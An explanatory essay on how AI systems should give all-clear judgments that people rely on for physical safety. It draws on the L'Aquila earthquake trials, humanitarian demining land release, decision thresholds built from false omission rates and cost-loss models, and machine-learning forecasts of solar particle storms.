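# How AI Systems Should Issue All-Clear Judgments That People Rely on for Physical Safety

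## What an all-clear is and how it goes wrong

An all-clear is a judgment that a specific danger is absent or over, and people drop precautions because of it. A radiologist who reports "no cancer seen" gives one, and so does a fire officer who tells tenants they can go back inside. AI systems now give such judgments, or supply part of the evidence for them, in medicine, weather forecasting, security screening, structural inspection and cyber security. It is not yet settled whether a machine should make the final judgment, or under what conditions.

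Whoever issues an all-clear has to name the danger, because the all-clear covers only that danger. For example, a building free of gas may still have a cracked staircase.

An all-clear leads people to drop precautions that a warning would prompt them to take, and its errors are often harder to notice. After a false alarm, meaning a warning or a refusal to clear when there is no danger, people lose time or money but usually learn before long that nothing was wrong. A false all-clear, given when the danger is present, looks at first exactly like a correct one, because the patient goes home or the tenants go to bed either way. Often the harm itself is the first sign of the mistake, and if the danger passes without hurting anyone, the mistake may never be discovered.

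### The reassurance at L'Aquila

A false all-clear issued by people without AI went through three levels of criminal court, and the judges looked closely at who had relied on it. From October 2008, a long swarm of small earthquakes shook the city of L'Aquila in central Italy. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011), a feature in *Nature*, reports the prosecutor's count of 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, added to the alarm by predicting tremors from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists do not accept.

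On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 shock hit the city. The regional civil protection office announced the same day that it expected no more shocks, according to *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018), a legal commentary on the case. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national civil protection department, then called the government's expert commission on major risks to a meeting in L'Aquila the next day. In a phone call to a local official, he described the meeting as a "media operation" to reassure the public, according to *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015).

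The experts met for an hour. Enzo Boschi, then president of the national geophysics institute, was asked whether the swarm might lead up to an earthquake like the one that levelled the city in 1703. According to the minutes, he answered that this was unlikely in the short term but that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded".

On television, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head and a hydraulic engineer, instead told an interviewer that there was "no danger" and that the tremors were a good sign because they kept discharging energy, an idea most scientists reject. When the journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, he recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting, but it aired afterward.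 Viewers could easily take it for the experts' finding, and the commission issued no formal statement that might have corrected that impression. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), an economics paper on the earthquake's effects, describes the public statements as contradicting what the committee had concluded.

Many families in L'Aquila had a rule that they left the house after a strong tremor, because a stronger one might follow. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told Hall that on such nights in his childhood the children slept in the car while their father stood in the piazza. On the night of 5 April 2009 two shocks of about magnitude 4 came, at 22:48 and 00:39. Neither was stronger than the shock of 30 March, and the prosecution later argued that this made the official reassurance look correct. Vittorini discussed with his wife and daughter whether to go out, remembered what the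 authorities had been saying, and persuaded them to stay. Maurizio Cora, a lawyer, had taken his family to the castle grounds after the March shock, but this time they talked it over and stayed at home. Vittorini recalls that the old people went outside after the first shock and stayed there all night, while those used to television and science stayed in. At 3:32 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck and killed 309 people in the area, including Vittorini's wife and daughter and Cora's wife and two daughters.

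No one knows how many residents changed their behaviour because of the reassurance. The criminal case concerned 29 people who, the prosecution said, would otherwise have gone outside. The evidence came mostly from relatives' recollections of what the dead had decided, and Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* noted that the defence called these recollections unreliable. Such testimony can show that particular families relied on the reassurance, but not how many people across the city did.

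In October 2012 the court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Before the trial began, more than 5,000 members of the scientific community had signed an open letter protesting that the seven faced charges for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The judge, Marco Billi, rejected that description. He faulted them for a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk, which he said persuaded people that they would be safe indoors.

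In November 2014, the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, upholding his conviction for 13 of the deaths and overturning it for the other 16. The Supreme Court of Cassation confirmed both decisions a year later. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted, according to the Italian news agency AGI (2016).

Much of the legal argument was about whether words can cause a death when the listener remains free to ignore them. Billi had relied on a social science theory about how institutions shape collective behaviour, which the appeal judges rejected because it had not been scientifically validated. Crispi explains that they started instead from the common experience that people give weight to official statements backed by science, and then considered each victim individually. They asked whether the person had been in the habit of going outside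 after a tremor, whether the official's words had reached and reassured them, and whether they had changed their habit as a result. The same questions would work for any all-clear, since they distinguish a statement that people merely heard from one that led them to drop a precaution.

Relying on an all-clear can also count against people. In a later civil case, judges refused compensation to the families of seven students who died in the L'Aquila earthquake (L'Indipendente, *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti*, 2024). The judges blamed the deaths on the students' "incautious" decision to stay in the building and ordered the families to pay about 14,000 euros in legal costs.

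### Explicit and implied all-clears

De Bernardinis gave an explicit all-clear when he mentioned the danger in the interview and denied it. "No cancer seen" and "safe to re-enter" are also explicit. An all-clear is implied when nobody has declared anything safe, but people take the absence of an alarm to mean safety. For example, a school trip goes ahead because the weather service has issued no storm warning, or a passenger walks on because the airport scanner stays quiet.

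The conduct of the L'Aquila scientists fell somewhere between the two, and the prosecutors themselves disagreed about it. Giuseppina Fodaroni, the prosecutor at the Court of Cassation, argued that the experts had found no change in the chance of a major earthquake, and that this message was "neutral" and therefore did not reassure anyone. Romolo Como, the prosecutor in the appeal, said that someone had raised the energy-discharge idea at the meeting and no expert had objected. Fodaroni's view prevailed in court, but it doesn't fully account for how people take in information. If residents believe that the experts would speak up about any real danger, then a neutral message, or none, can send them back to bed as surely as a televised remark about having a glass of wine.

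Implied all-clears matter a great deal for AI because many systems only raise alarms. A program that marks suspicious scans or suspicious network traffic may never display the word "safe", but its users can come to treat whatever it leaves unmarked as cleared. This is especially likely if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for themselves. An implied all-clear also lacks the details that would let someone question it, such as which danger it covers and how long it holds. The absence of an alarm can also mean that the system isn't working, as when a smoke detector is silent because its battery is dead.

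### Four outcomes and their rates

Whether explicit or implied, an all-clear can be right or wrong, and so can a warning. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System clears the case** | False all-clear | Correct all-clear |
| **System warns or refuses to clear** | Correct warning | False alarm |

Four rates describe how often each outcome occurs. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the danger is present. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe cases that it clears. The *false omission rate* is the share of cleared cases that are dangerous.

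Developers tend to advertise sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases the system flags, and specificity, the share of safe cases it clears. But a person deciding whether to walk back into a building knows only that the system has cleared it. That person needs the false omission rate, the share of cleared cases that are actually dangerous, which depends on the base rate of danger as well as on the system.

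Suppose a system with 95 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity checks 10,000 buildings after a storm, and 1 percent of them are dangerous. It flags 95 of the 100 dangerous buildings and clears the other 5. It clears 5,940 of the 9,900 safe buildings and flags the other 3,960. It therefore gives 5,945 all-clears, 5 of which are false. Now suppose the same system checks a district where the storm was worse and 10 percent of the buildings are dangerous.

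| | Base rate 1 percent | Base rate 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous buildings | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct warnings | 95 | 950 |
| False all-clears | 5 | 50 |
| Safe buildings | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Correct all-clears | 5,940 | 5,400 |
| False alarms | 3,960 | 3,600 |
| All clearances | 5,945 | 5,450 |
| False omission rate | 0.08 percent (1 in 1,189) | 0.92 percent (1 in 109) |

The same system's all-clear is about eleven times as likely to be false in the second district as in the first. A building it has cleared in the second district is almost as risky as an unchecked building in the first.

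The system clears 5 percent of dangerous buildings and 60 percent of safe ones, so a clearance divides the odds of danger by 12 (60/5) in either district. In the first district, the odds fall from 1:99 to 1:1,188. In the second, they fall from 1:9 to only 1:108. An all-clear lowers the existing risk, so people who do not know what that risk was cannot tell how safe they are afterwards. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both districts, which real systems do not guarantee.

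The starting risk had shifted at L'Aquila. Thomas Jordan, who chaired an international review of the events, told Hall that a medium-sized shock in a swarm can raise the short-term risk of a major earthquake between 100-fold and nearly 1,000-fold, although the overall risk remains low. In 1988, the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues studied swarms in three other Italian localities and found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2 percent of the time. Grandori thought the figure probably held for L'Aquila too. At that rate, an official who announced "no danger" after every medium-sized shock would be right about 98 times in 100, but would have a sensitivity of zero because they would also have announced it before every major earthquake. A good record of correct all-clears can therefore come entirely from a low base rate, without any ability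 to detect danger.

There are four main views on how AI systems should handle all-clears. The first is that a person must always give the all-clear, whatever the AI finds. The second is that the AI should state how large the risk is and let others decide what to do. The third is that the AI should be allowed to clear cases alone wherever it misses no more dangers than people do. The fourth is that the AI should clear only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a named person or a further test.

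## The view that only a person should give the all-clear

People who hold this view are happy for AI to search for danger and raise alarms, but they want a named person to declare a place safe. When a false all-clear kills someone, people will want to know why it happened, who is accountable and how to prevent the next one. Supporters think only a process that ends with an accountable person can meet those demands.

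Humanitarian demining, the removal of mines and other explosives so that civilians can use land again, is a detailed example of such a process. It ends with an all-clear that people rely on when they farm, build and send their children to school.

### How deminers declare land safe

Deminers call the process land release. *Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026), published by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describes its three stages.

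In the first, non-technical survey, a team collects evidence without entering the suspect area. It interviews residents and former soldiers, studies minefield maps, and looks at the area from a safe distance or with a drone. The land becomes a "suspected hazardous area" if the evidence is indirect, such as good farmland that nobody uses, and a "confirmed hazardous area" if it is direct, such as a visible mine. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the authorities *cancel* the area, which means they remove it from the hazard map.

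The next step is technical survey, in which teams enter the area with detectors, machines or dogs to find where the contamination begins and ends. Where they find no sign of it, the authorities *reduce* the hazardous area. The remaining land goes to clearance, where deminers search systematically and remove or destroy the explosives down to a set depth, and only this land counts as *cleared*.

People may walk on cancelled, reduced and cleared land, though the searches behind the three differ greatly. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an advisory note from the United Nations Mine Action Service, gives sample criteria. A country might cancel land that farmers have worked for three years to a depth of 10 centimetres, if two informants besides the landowner confirm it. It might reduce land after one mine detection dog has covered all of it or deminers have processed at least a quarter of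 it by hand.

All three routes have to meet the standard of "all reasonable effort." A country has met it when spending more would be unreasonable given the expected results, and each national authority works out what that means locally. Some risk remains even when the standard is met. UNMAS lists several reasons explosives may remain: surveyors overlook an informant, the equipment cannot detect a certain item, a landslide moves a mine, or someone makes a mistake.

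The resulting all-clear therefore certifies that accredited people did specified work on a specified area, to a specified depth. It is not a guarantee that the land holds no mines. A representative of the state signs the completion certificate in an official rather than a personal capacity, confirming that the records are complete and the work met the standard. Those records include survey reports, equipment tests, training records and maps of the explosives found.

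One of the note's fictional examples, which draw on field experience, shows why the records matter. Someone finds a mine near a community where deminers have worked. Investigators use the completion reports to establish that the mine lay outside the area assigned for clearance, and they absolve the demining organisation. The authority then reviews its criteria for cancelling land.

### Gasser's argument

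Russell Gasser, a consultant who has studied failed demining technologies since the 1990s, doubts that AI could take part in such a process. In his July 2024 editorial, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, he asked readers whether they would walk on land that an unproven technology had declared safe. He objected that the proposed machine learning systems leave no audit trail, so after a serious error investigators would be unable to work out what had gone wrong or be sure of preventing a repeat.

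He also objected to the secrecy around training data. Two systems with identical hardware and software can behave differently if their developers trained them on different examples, and most companies do not disclose which examples they used. Gasser wrote that a drone linked to an AI system could detect a few types of mine more than 95 percent of the time when they lay visible on the surface, but that buried mines, unfamiliar types and improvised devices were far harder to detect.

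Even for visible mines, a 95 percent detection rate is much too low for an all-clear, because the all-clear covers every mine in the field. Suppose a field holds 20 visible mines and the system has a 95 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others. It will find all 20 only about 36 percent of the time. If the chance per mine rose to 99.5 percent, the system would still miss at least one mine in about 10 percent of such fields.

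Gasser's argument is weaker where he cites a test in which large language models gave false but plausible answers 3 to 16 percent of the time, because that is weak evidence about software trained to recognise mines in photographs. He does welcome AI for translation, reporting, planning and teaching people about explosive hazards, and he is open to machine learning in safety-critical work once independent specialists have tested it as rigorously as other demining methods.

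### What has changed since 2024

Demining standards have since given drones and satellites a larger role. Rabie and Basto report that IMAS 07.11, the international standard on land release, now includes remote sensing in both kinds of survey. Ukraine's 2024 state standard on land release also recognises drone and satellite imagery, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*.

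The independent testing that Gasser wanted has moved more slowly. Rabie and Basto say that the field lacks commonly accepted protocols for testing remote sensing, which makes it hard for national authorities to authorise its use. Among detection systems, only the metal detector has a dedicated test protocol in the international standards, and that protocol dates from 2003. A working group that GICHD co-chairs planned a subgroup to deal with this. GICHD's *Minutes 2nd ITG Meeting* (2025) describes the subgroup as "still pending" in March 2025. Its *ITG Meeting minutes* (2025) record that the HALO Trust, a demining charity, offered that October to lead the subgroup's setup. Ordinary cameras also still cannot see a buried mine, however good their software is.

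Norwegian People's Aid, which has nearly 400 operational demining staff in Ukraine, has used AI on drone photographs since December 2023. A program called SpotlightAI marks suspected explosives, and a person confirms each mark, labels it suspect or removes it. *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, Htut's study for the organisation, first examined a year of ordinary operations from March 2024. Teams used the program at 13.4 percent of sites, yet it helped to identify or process 76.4 percent of the confirmed hazardous area. But the vendor supplied the usage data, and some land may count twice because clearance teams photographed it again. Teams may also have favoured the program at sites where they already expected mines.

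Htut then compared two survey teams over about six weeks in August and September 2025, one with the program and one without.

| | Team without AI | Team with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours processing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Sites or villages covered | 11 | 4 |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Total size of those areas | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |
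| Share of the assigned land | 1.71 percent | 4.88 percent |

Htut uses the last row as a stand-in for accuracy and concludes that the team with AI was 2.85 times as accurate, but the study's design doesn't support that conclusion. The teams surveyed different villages, so the team with AI may have had more contaminated ones, and it also spent twice as long flying. Marking a larger area as hazardous isn't necessarily more accurate, since Htut says elsewhere that good evidence lets surveyors draw tighter boundaries. Most importantly for an all-clear, nobody went back to count what either team had missed.

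In this work AI finds hazardous land and people release it, as the first view requires. The program can still influence an all-clear indirectly. When a survey team finds no evidence at a site, it records no hazardous area and recommends removing the site from the national database. If the team relies on the software to spot mines, it bases these decisions partly on the photographs the program left unmarked. A person reviews every point the program marks, but Htut does not describe a similar check of the unmarked photographs.

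### Detectors that report their own uncertainty

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology partly answer Gasser by proposing a detector that shows the deminer how far to trust it. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), they trained a neural network to sort images of explosives into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. Their method runs the network 100 times on each image, randomly switching off some of its units each time. The average of the 100 outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures the network's uncertainty. High variance means that small changes inside the network alter its answer a great deal, so the answer deserves less trust.

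The network classified all the clean test images correctly. The researchers then altered an image of a grenade to fool the network, using changes a person would hardly notice. One type of attack made the network mistake the grenade for a landmine, but its uncertainty rose from 0.222 to between 2.454 and 5.614, which would have been a useful warning. Another made it mistake the grenade for a projectile, and the mildest version raised the uncertainty only to 0.278. Elsewhere, the network correctly classified a noisy image with an uncertainty of 0.839, so a cut-off low enough to catch the mildest attack would also have rejected that correct answer.

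Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that it used simulated images. All four of the network's categories are explosives, so it also cannot classify a patch of ground as empty, which an all-clear would require.

The same group later compared five detection methods on inert PFM-1 mines, small plastic mines that aircraft scatter, in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026). They called for more attention to precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision helps a deminer decide how much digging an alarm justifies, but it doesn't measure how many mines lie where the system raised no alarm. The project presents its systems as support for human operators, and Rochester Institute of Technology's *Advancing Operational Landmine Detection Through UAV-Based Multi-Sensor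 Sensing and Artificial Intelligence* still calls handheld metal detectors the "gold standard".

### The same view in radiology and industry

American radiologists took a similar position in June 2020, when the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the Food and Drug Administration about AI that reads scans without a physician. They thought the agency was unlikely to be able to assure that such systems were safe and effective without more rigorous testing and surveillance. Their objection was about the evidence and oversight that existed in 2020, so later trials of AI clearing scans alone are directly relevant to it.

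A more recent statement covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and factory machinery. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the US and six other countries write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. They add that "humans are responsible for functional safety", by which they mean physical safety.

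The guidance is voluntary, and its wording is weaker than a ban. Its example is language models, and it is unclear how far the sentence applies to other kinds of machine learning, such as programs that predict equipment failures. CISA and its partners allow those programs to make recommendations, and advise operators to learn how often the programs raise false alarms and how often they miss problems. But in a worked example about predicting generator failures, the only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. They omit the false all-clear, in which the program finds nothing wrong with a generator that is about to fail.

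### Objections

People miss dangers too. Mines that contain little metal are hard to find with a metal detector, and Rabie and Basto report that some countries require clearance to depths that detectors cannot reliably reach. Gasser says that people already do some safety-critical tasks to a very high standard, but he gives no miss rate for manual clearance to compare with a machine's. The official who signs a completion certificate may not have searched the land, and relies on instruments and other people's reports. Human responsibility makes it easier to trace an error and assign blame, but it doesn't by itself make the error less likely. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss whatever it misses, and if that happens, the person giving the all-clear adds little protection.

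People are also scarce. The Institute for Security Studies (2025) reports large cuts in mine action funding, especially for African programmes. Scientific American reports one estimate that demining Ukraine could take more than 750 years with current resources. Faster tools would help. According to the drone news site DroneXL, the Rochester group found that a drone-mounted metal detector was about as accurate as a handheld one and surveyed land roughly ten times as fast.

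Slow clearance also leads to deaths and injuries. Lekhak reports in *Researchers are combining drones and AI to make removing land mines faster* that mines killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, and that 90 percent of them were civilians. Faster clearance would not have saved all of them, because armies are still laying mines. But delay also keeps deminers working on false alarms, and a metal detector can give 100 of these for every real explosive. False alarms can endanger deminers as well as slow them down. Most of the deaths that operators reported to an international accident database between 1977 and 2024 happened while someone was investigating a signal by hand.

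Supporters of the first view can answer that AI can save lives by showing deminers where to start, without giving the all-clear itself. Baur, who helped develop a drone system that reportedly detects about 90 percent of its targets, told Scientific American that it helps to find the worst contamination before people go in. He presents the system as an addition to manual clearance, which covers the ground inch by inch.

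But much of the possible saving would come from not clearing land that has no mines. In another of UNMAS's fictional examples, deminers found no mines in more than 60 percent of the areas they cleared. To avoid that work, someone has to decide earlier that the land is safe, and AI can help only if finding nothing counts as evidence. Rabie and Basto ask what quality checks and accreditation would make remote-sensing results credible enough for that purpose. Without agreed tests, an official who cancels land because a drone survey found nothing does not know how many mines such a survey usually misses.

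## The view that AI should state the risk and let others decide

If Grandori's figure held for L'Aquila, the experts who met there could have told people that the chance of a major earthquake was about 2 percent. A family that could sleep in its car would have given up little to avoid that risk, while the city could have avoided it only by emptying hospitals and closing businesses. The family might sensibly have gone outside while the city stayed open, but De Bernardinis gave both the same answer when he said there was "no danger."

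Supporters of this view want an AI system to report how likely the danger is and leave the verdict to whoever bears the consequences. The system's probabilities have to be calibrated, so that when it reports a 1 percent chance of danger, the danger is present in about 1 in 100 cases. The person who receives a probability also needs a rule for turning it into a decision.

### Deriving the clearance threshold

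The clearance threshold is the highest probability of danger at which an all-clear is still worth giving. It depends on how bad the two mistakes are. Let L be the loss if people drop their precautions and the danger is real, C the loss from withholding clearance in a safe case, and p the probability of danger. Correct decisions have zero loss.

Someone who clears the case loses L with probability p, so clearing costs pL on average. Someone who withholds clearance wastes C whenever the case was safe, which has probability 1 − p, so withholding costs (1 − p)C on average. Clearing is the better choice when

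pL < (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) < C, and therefore

p < C/(C + L)

Suppose an AI system reports a 1 percent chance of danger to two users. One would lose 1,000 times as much from a false all-clear as from a needless precaution, and the other only 20 times as much.

| | L is 1,000 times C | L is 20 times C |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance threshold | 1/1,001, about 0.1 percent | 1/21, about 5 percent |
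| Average cost of clearing at p = 1 percent | 10 C | 0.2 C |
| Average cost of withholding at p = 1 percent | 0.99 C | 0.99 C |
| Better choice | Withhold | Clear |

A system that answered only "clear" or "not clear" would give one of these two users the wrong advice, even if it estimated the risk accurately. The same problem arises with the storm-damaged buildings described earlier, where 0.08 percent of cleared buildings were dangerous in one district and 0.92 percent in the other. The user with the 5 percent threshold could rely on an all-clear in either district, but the user with the 0.1 percent threshold could rely on one only in the first.

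Anyone who gives all-clears has already put deaths and inconvenience on one scale, whether or not they wrote the numbers down, though some people object to doing so. An official who clears buildings only when the risk is 1 percent or lower is acting as if a false all-clear were 99 times as bad as a needless closure. The formula assumes that clearing and withholding are the only choices. A third option, such as passing the case on, would change the thresholds.

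### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have used a similar rule for about a century. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström worked out in 1922 when a weather warning is worth acting on, and the American meteorologist J. C. Thompson developed the reasoning in the 1950s. In their cost-loss model, C is the cost of protection, which the user pays whether or not the bad weather comes. L is what an unprotected user loses if it does come, and p is the probability that it will. An unprotected user loses pL on average, so the user should go without protection when pL is less than C, which means when p is less than C/L.

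The two formulas differ in when they count C. The cost-loss model counts it on both cold and mild nights, because a fruit grower who lights heaters against frost burns the same fuel on either. The clearance formula counts it only on mild nights, when the heaters were unnecessary. The formulas lead to the same decision if L in the clearance formula is the loss from frost minus the cost of the fuel saved by leaving the heaters off.

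For the same C and L, the two formulas give similar thresholds when L is much larger than C. If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 5 percent in the cost-loss model and 4.8 percent in the clearance formula. The difference grows as L gets closer to C. If L is only twice C, the thresholds are 50 and 33 percent.

### What withholding clearance costs

C is easy to underestimate because precautions can also do harm. Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes near the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Such an evacuation harms people whether or not the danger is real, so the cost-loss accounting suits it better.

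Other harms from withholding an all-clear are less dramatic. A doctor who won't clear a healthy patient may order a biopsy that carries its own risks, and the next patient waits longer for care. A farmer loses the income from a safe field that stays on a hazard map. C and L can also fall on different people. If a factory might have a gas leak, the owner pays for the shutdown and the workers breathe any gas that leaks, so an owner who sets the threshold has a reason to exaggerate C. Leaving the verdict to "whoever bears the consequences" doesn't settle whether the owner or the workers should decide.

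Repeated false alarms may also cause harm if people stop heeding warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different shares of false warnings. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States. They found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. It also did not match what residents believed the share to be.

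*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a forecast and computer advice. Participants whose advice included more false alarms trusted it less and made worse decisions, though slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice, which supports the case for stating the risk.

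Simmons and Sutter counted real casualties but could not observe why people failed to shelter. The surveys relied on what people said they did, and nobody in the experiment was in danger. Together, these studies justify raising C to account for lost trust, but the size of the increase is uncertain and probably varies from one danger to another.

### All-clears for astronauts

Space weather forecasters have discussed all-clears more explicitly than most. Eruptions on the Sun sometimes accelerate protons to a large fraction of the speed of light, causing a solar particle storm. The protons can break DNA and raise the risk of cancer, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Providing the Artemis mission with solar radiation forecasts* (2026). Ali, Sadykov and colleagues calculate in *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) that protons at the lower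 end of the hazardous energies take at least 69 minutes to reach Earth, and protons with ten times as much energy take at least 23 minutes.

The cost of a precaution depends on what the astronauts are doing. A crew inside NASA's Orion capsule can stack stowed equipment along the cabin walls as extra shielding and carry on working. An astronaut on a spacewalk has to abandon the job, but also has far more to lose by staying. Astronomy's *Space weather forecasting needs an upgrade to protect future Artemis astronauts* puts the possible dose inside a spacesuit during a large storm at 10 times the recommended lifetime limit. A large storm did occur in 1972, between the Apollo 16 and Apollo 17 flights to the Moon, and NOAA's *Artemis II Returns* (2026) describes the crews as fortunate to have avoided its peak. (NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, issues the official American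 space weather forecasts.)

Sadykov, Kosovichev and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Solar Proton Events with Machine Learning*, counted 101 storm days among 3,501 days between June 2010 and December 2019, a base rate of 2.9 percent. Without a forecast, a user who accepts a risk of up to 5 percent would clear every day, and a user who accepts only up to 0.1 percent would clear none. A forecast helps the first user if it identifies unusually dangerous days. To help the second, it must identify days about 30 times safer than average, which is much harder.

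*A treatment of the all-clear problem for solar energetic particle events* (2024) calls all-clears a relatively overlooked part of storm prediction and reports that spacecraft detect only one storm for every several hundred solar eruptions. For each zone of the Sun's Earth-facing side, its method looks for the weakest eruption that could cause a storm, measured by flare size and the speed of the ejected material. A forecaster could then give an all-clear for anything weaker. These minimums are based on few past storms, though, so a weaker eruption could still cause a storm. The paper also includes a request for mission operators to say what they mean by "all clear", since different operators will probably need different definitions.

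The CLEAR center at the University of Michigan uses two such definitions, described in *CLEAR Space Weather Center of Excellence* (Zhao, 2023). For general mission planning, an all-clear means that the flux of protons above 100 million electronvolts will not exceed 1 proton flux unit. For spacewalks, it means that the flux of protons above 10 million electronvolts will not exceed 10 units. One unit is one proton crossing a square centimetre each second from a given spread of directions. Ideally, forecasts would cover the next 6 and 24 hours.

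These definitions specify how much radiation counts as a danger, but they don't set the clearance threshold, which is how small the chance of exceeding that level must be before someone opens the hatch. In 2024, Juha-Pekka Luntama, who heads the European Space Agency's space weather office, told Meteorological Technology International that the task is like planning a picnic, where people want to know when there won't be a thunderstorm. He added that when no active regions are visible on the Sun, forecasters can say only that an eruption is less likely.

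### How the choice of losses decides which forecast is better

In their 2021 study, Sadykov and colleagues compared a neural network with NOAA's daily forecasts, which human forecasters adjust by hand. They scored both with a formula that penalises missed storms more heavily as a weight α rises:

score = 1 − (2/(α + 1)) × (α × share of storm days missed + share of quiet days flagged)

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The weight, α, depends on how bad a missed storm is (L) compared with a needless precaution (C). Quiet days outnumbered storm days by about 34 to 1, so α equals L/C divided by 34. A weight of 1 therefore suits someone for whom a missed storm is about 34 times as bad as a needless precaution, and a weight of 10 suits someone for whom it is about 340 times as bad.

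At a weight of 1, the network scored 0.820 and NOAA 0.786. At 10, they scored 0.920 and 0.817. Below 1, their scores were mostly similar, so a user whose L is 20 times C (a weight of 0.6) would have had little reason to prefer the network. NOAA scored higher on both versions of the Heidke skill score, a common measure of forecast accuracy that has no adjustable weight for misses.

The network could catch all 35 storm days in the test period only by also flagging about 40 percent of the quiet days, which meant roughly 500 false alarms. That might still be worthwhile for someone whose L is 1,000 times C, because 500 needless precautions add up to half the loss from one missed storm. But Sadykov and colleagues had too little data for a separate validation set, so they used the test days to decide when to stop training and where to put the cut-offs. The network would therefore probably do worse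 on new storms.

NOAA gave only a 1 percent chance of a storm on 14 of the 101 storm days. Those 14 storms don't prove that its probabilities were wrong, though Sadykov and colleagues say the official forecast failed to capture them at all. If NOAA had given a 1 percent chance on 1,400 days, we would expect about 14 storms on those days even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But NOAA never gave a chance below 1 percent, so a cautious user with a threshold of 0.1 percent could not have relied on its forecasts for an all-clear, however well calibrated they were.

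### Models from 2025 and 2026

Several newer models also predict storms a day ahead. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Energetic Particle Forecasting with Multi-Task Deep Learning*, tested a family of neural networks called SEPNet on 33 storms and 30 storm-free periods. The best version predicted 64 percent of the storms, and 24 percent of its alarms were false, compared with 56 percent and 36 percent for earlier models of the same kind.

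Storms made up more than half of that test set, which makes the share of false alarms look low. If storms occurred on 4.5 percent of days and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 88 percent of its alarms would be false. The true share might be lower, because most of the storm-free periods in the test included strong flares and were unusually hard to tell apart from storms.

The same group's SEPNET-PRISM does much better on quiet days. *Realtime forecasting of solar energetic particle event and proton flux* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 14,464 days of data, including 650 storm days. Ali and colleagues had a different task, predicting storms 15 to 60 minutes ahead from electrons, which leave the Sun with the protons but travel faster. The ranges for their better model, Slim-TSF, cover nine combinations of warning time and length of data.

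| | SEPNet, best version (2025) | SEPNET-PRISM (2026) | Slim-TSF (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 24 hours | 24 hours | 15 to 60 minutes |
| Storm cases missed | 36 percent | 31 percent | 0 to 27 percent |
| Alarms that were false | 24 percent | 27 percent | 39 to 82 percent |
| Quiet cases flagged | 22 percent | 1.7 percent | 0.9 to 6.1 percent |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in what counts as a case and how common storms are. Kasapis, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Review of Machine Learning Models for Solar Energetic Particle Prediction*, found this problem throughout the field. Most of the 24 models they reviewed are proofs of concept, and the developers chose different targets, data and measures of success.

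None of the papers lists a false omission rate, but we can estimate one for SEPNET-PRISM. In its full dataset, 4.5 percent of days were storm days. At that base rate, about 1.5 percent of the days it cleared would be storm days. That is about a third of the base rate, but still about 15 times the risk that a user with a 0.1 percent threshold would accept.

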